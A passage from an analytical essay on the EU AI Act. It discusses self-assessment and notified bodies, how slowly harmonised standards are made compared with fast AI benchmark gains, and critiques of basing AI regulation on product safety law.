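Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought in 2021 that notified bodies designated under the AI Act might never be needed, because the Commission hoped to have standards in place before the law applied, and biometrics companies could then assess themselves. Because the standards are late, self-assessment by these companies is unlikely in the first years.

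Pressure to postpone the law can be strong even when few companies are waiting for certificates. The EU delayed the high-risk duties in July 2026, before companies had any AI certificates to wait for. Legislators extended the device deadlines largely because hospitals might have run out of products. For AI, uncertainty about how to comply and a political wish to reduce burdens on business were apparently enough. Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that much of the language around the change was about simplification and competitiveness.

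Self-assessment also moves the work from certifiers to market surveillance authorities. In 2021 the Commission estimated that enforcing the whole draft Act would take between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff in each member state, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called "dangerously optimistic". The estimate is old and concerned a shorter law, but it suggests that these authorities might be short of staff. Such a shortage would attract less attention than a queue for certificates, because few companies will complain about not being inspected.

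Notified bodies also tell regulators what is going wrong. Most of what is known about the queue for device certificates comes from surveys of the 50 or so bodies that issue them. Providers of hiring software will assess it themselves, so nobody will have similar figures, and the EU could reach December 2027 without knowing how many providers are ready.

#### No older certificates

When medical device certification fell behind, the EU extended certificates issued under the old directives. Those certificates were sometimes weak, but someone had at least examined the manufacturer's quality system. Most AI systems have no older certificate to extend. If the standards are late, legislators can either postpone the duties, which leaves no AI-specific check in place, or let them begin without standards.

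In the meantime, discrimination and data protection law still apply to hiring software, and an infusion pump with an AI controller still needs its medical device certificate. But these laws mostly don't require a provider to show before sale that its system is accurate.

The lack of older certificates also has an advantage. Existing medical devices all needed assessment within a few years, but most existing AI systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption avoids a surge in assessments but leaves many of those systems unchecked.

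### Models change faster than standards

None of the products in the older cases changed as fast as AI. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can figure out how unfamiliar, game-like environments work. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

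The table compares those eight months with the time standards take. The drafting time for ordinary standards comes from CEN and CENELEC.

| | Months | Compared with the rise on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from under 1% to 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 | 8 | |
| Drafting an ordinary European standard | 31 | 4 times as long |
| EN 18286, from request to citation | 41 | 5 times as long |
| The Commission's target for harmonised standards | 48 | 6 times as long |
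| Average harmonised standard in 2024 | 73 | 9 times as long |

If a committee had chosen ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to identify models that need stricter safeguards, and the standard then took the average time, the Commission would cite it in 2032. The best models would have passed any plausible limit about five years earlier, and the test would no longer distinguish between them. No reform now under discussion would close a gap of this size.

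The same test also shows how hard it is to standardise a measurement. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than on the standard setup. If a standard named the test but didn't specify the setup, a company could choose between setups that give very different scores.

These figures exaggerate the problem for some high-risk systems. ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning, and a high score is weak evidence that a credit-scoring system treats people fairly. A bank may also use a statistical method that has hardly changed in twenty years. The problem is worse for products built on general-purpose models. If the company behind the hiring software switched to a new underlying model every six months, it would have switched six times between the request for EN 18286 and its citation.

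Committees can make standards last longer by standardising procedures instead of tests. Device makers still use the 2016 text of ISO 13485 because it describes how to run a quality system, whatever the device. An AI standard could likewise require a company to repeat its tests after every major change of model, and that requirement would go out of date slowly. But it wouldn't specify what result the company should aim for, and the more precisely a standard specifies that result, the sooner it will be out of date.

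### Does product safety law suit AI at all?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted the comparison from the start. They expected CEN and CENELEC to write the rules that companies would follow in practice, because ignoring a standard is expensive and risky. They described the two as "arcane electrical standardisation bodies with no fundamental rights experience". They also noted that the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards.

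They also saw a constitutional weakness. The Court of Justice's 1958 *Meroni* doctrine bars EU institutions from handing broad rule-making powers to private bodies. The more the courts treat harmonised standards as law, the more the Commission appears to have handed over such powers, and standards on discrimination make the problem harder to ignore. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the related concern that these standards can form part of EU law although no democratic body debates them before adoption.

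The Commission can reasonably answer the charge that private bodies are making the law by pointing out that it checks the standards before giving them legal effect. Those checks also take time, but relaxing them to get standards out faster would weaken the Commission's best defence against that charge.

They also objected that people harmed by an AI system had no right to complain to the authorities. The legislators partly fixed this in Article 85 of the Act as adopted, which lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. They also added Article 27, which requires public bodies and some private users, such as lenders, to assess the effect on people's rights before they use certain high-risk systems. These additions show that legislators can add to the product safety design without abandoning it, though critics can say they also prove that product safety law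 wasn't enough.

Later critics disagree about what is wrong with the Act. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if the Act's design ignores the structural differences between the two legal traditions. They want those applying the Act, and future lawmakers, to deal with the problem. *Retroactive implementation*, which examines whether the Act can implement an international convention on AI and human rights, says that "product safety is not for everything". Raposo has the opposite complaint, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. On this view, the 2026 changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only provided more time.

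History supports the view that the design is adaptable. The AI Act is based mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which the EU first used to remove trade barriers. The article's role has since grown, and Marusvić argues in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU* that it now supports a regulated market with public aims such as fundamental rights built in. Protecting rights through market law is therefore less of a departure than critics suggest.

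Others accept that the system is too slow but want to repair it. Adach says the system has adapted poorly to software, but regards the 2012 regulation as largely a success and asks for more agile procedures. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* calls for more flexibility while keeping the "proven basic principles".

*AI at work* (2021) describes specifications that need agreement only among their authors and can later become full standards. CEN and CENELEC are introducing similar documents for emerging fields. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would oblige standards bodies to ensure that civil society and academics can take part, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

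These repairs address speed and participation better than questions of value. With a quicker specification, the hiring software company might learn how to compare its results for men and women, but three authors who agree with each other have even less authority than a committee to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The design therefore seems to suit AI in a pump or a press brake, where the main danger is physical, better than AI that decides who gets a job or a loan.

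Replacing product safety law would not remove the difficulty. A public authority could assess hiring software before sale, as the European Medicines Agency assesses medicines. The authority would be more accountable than a standards committee, but it would still have to decide how many qualified applicants the software may overlook, without a better test for counting them.
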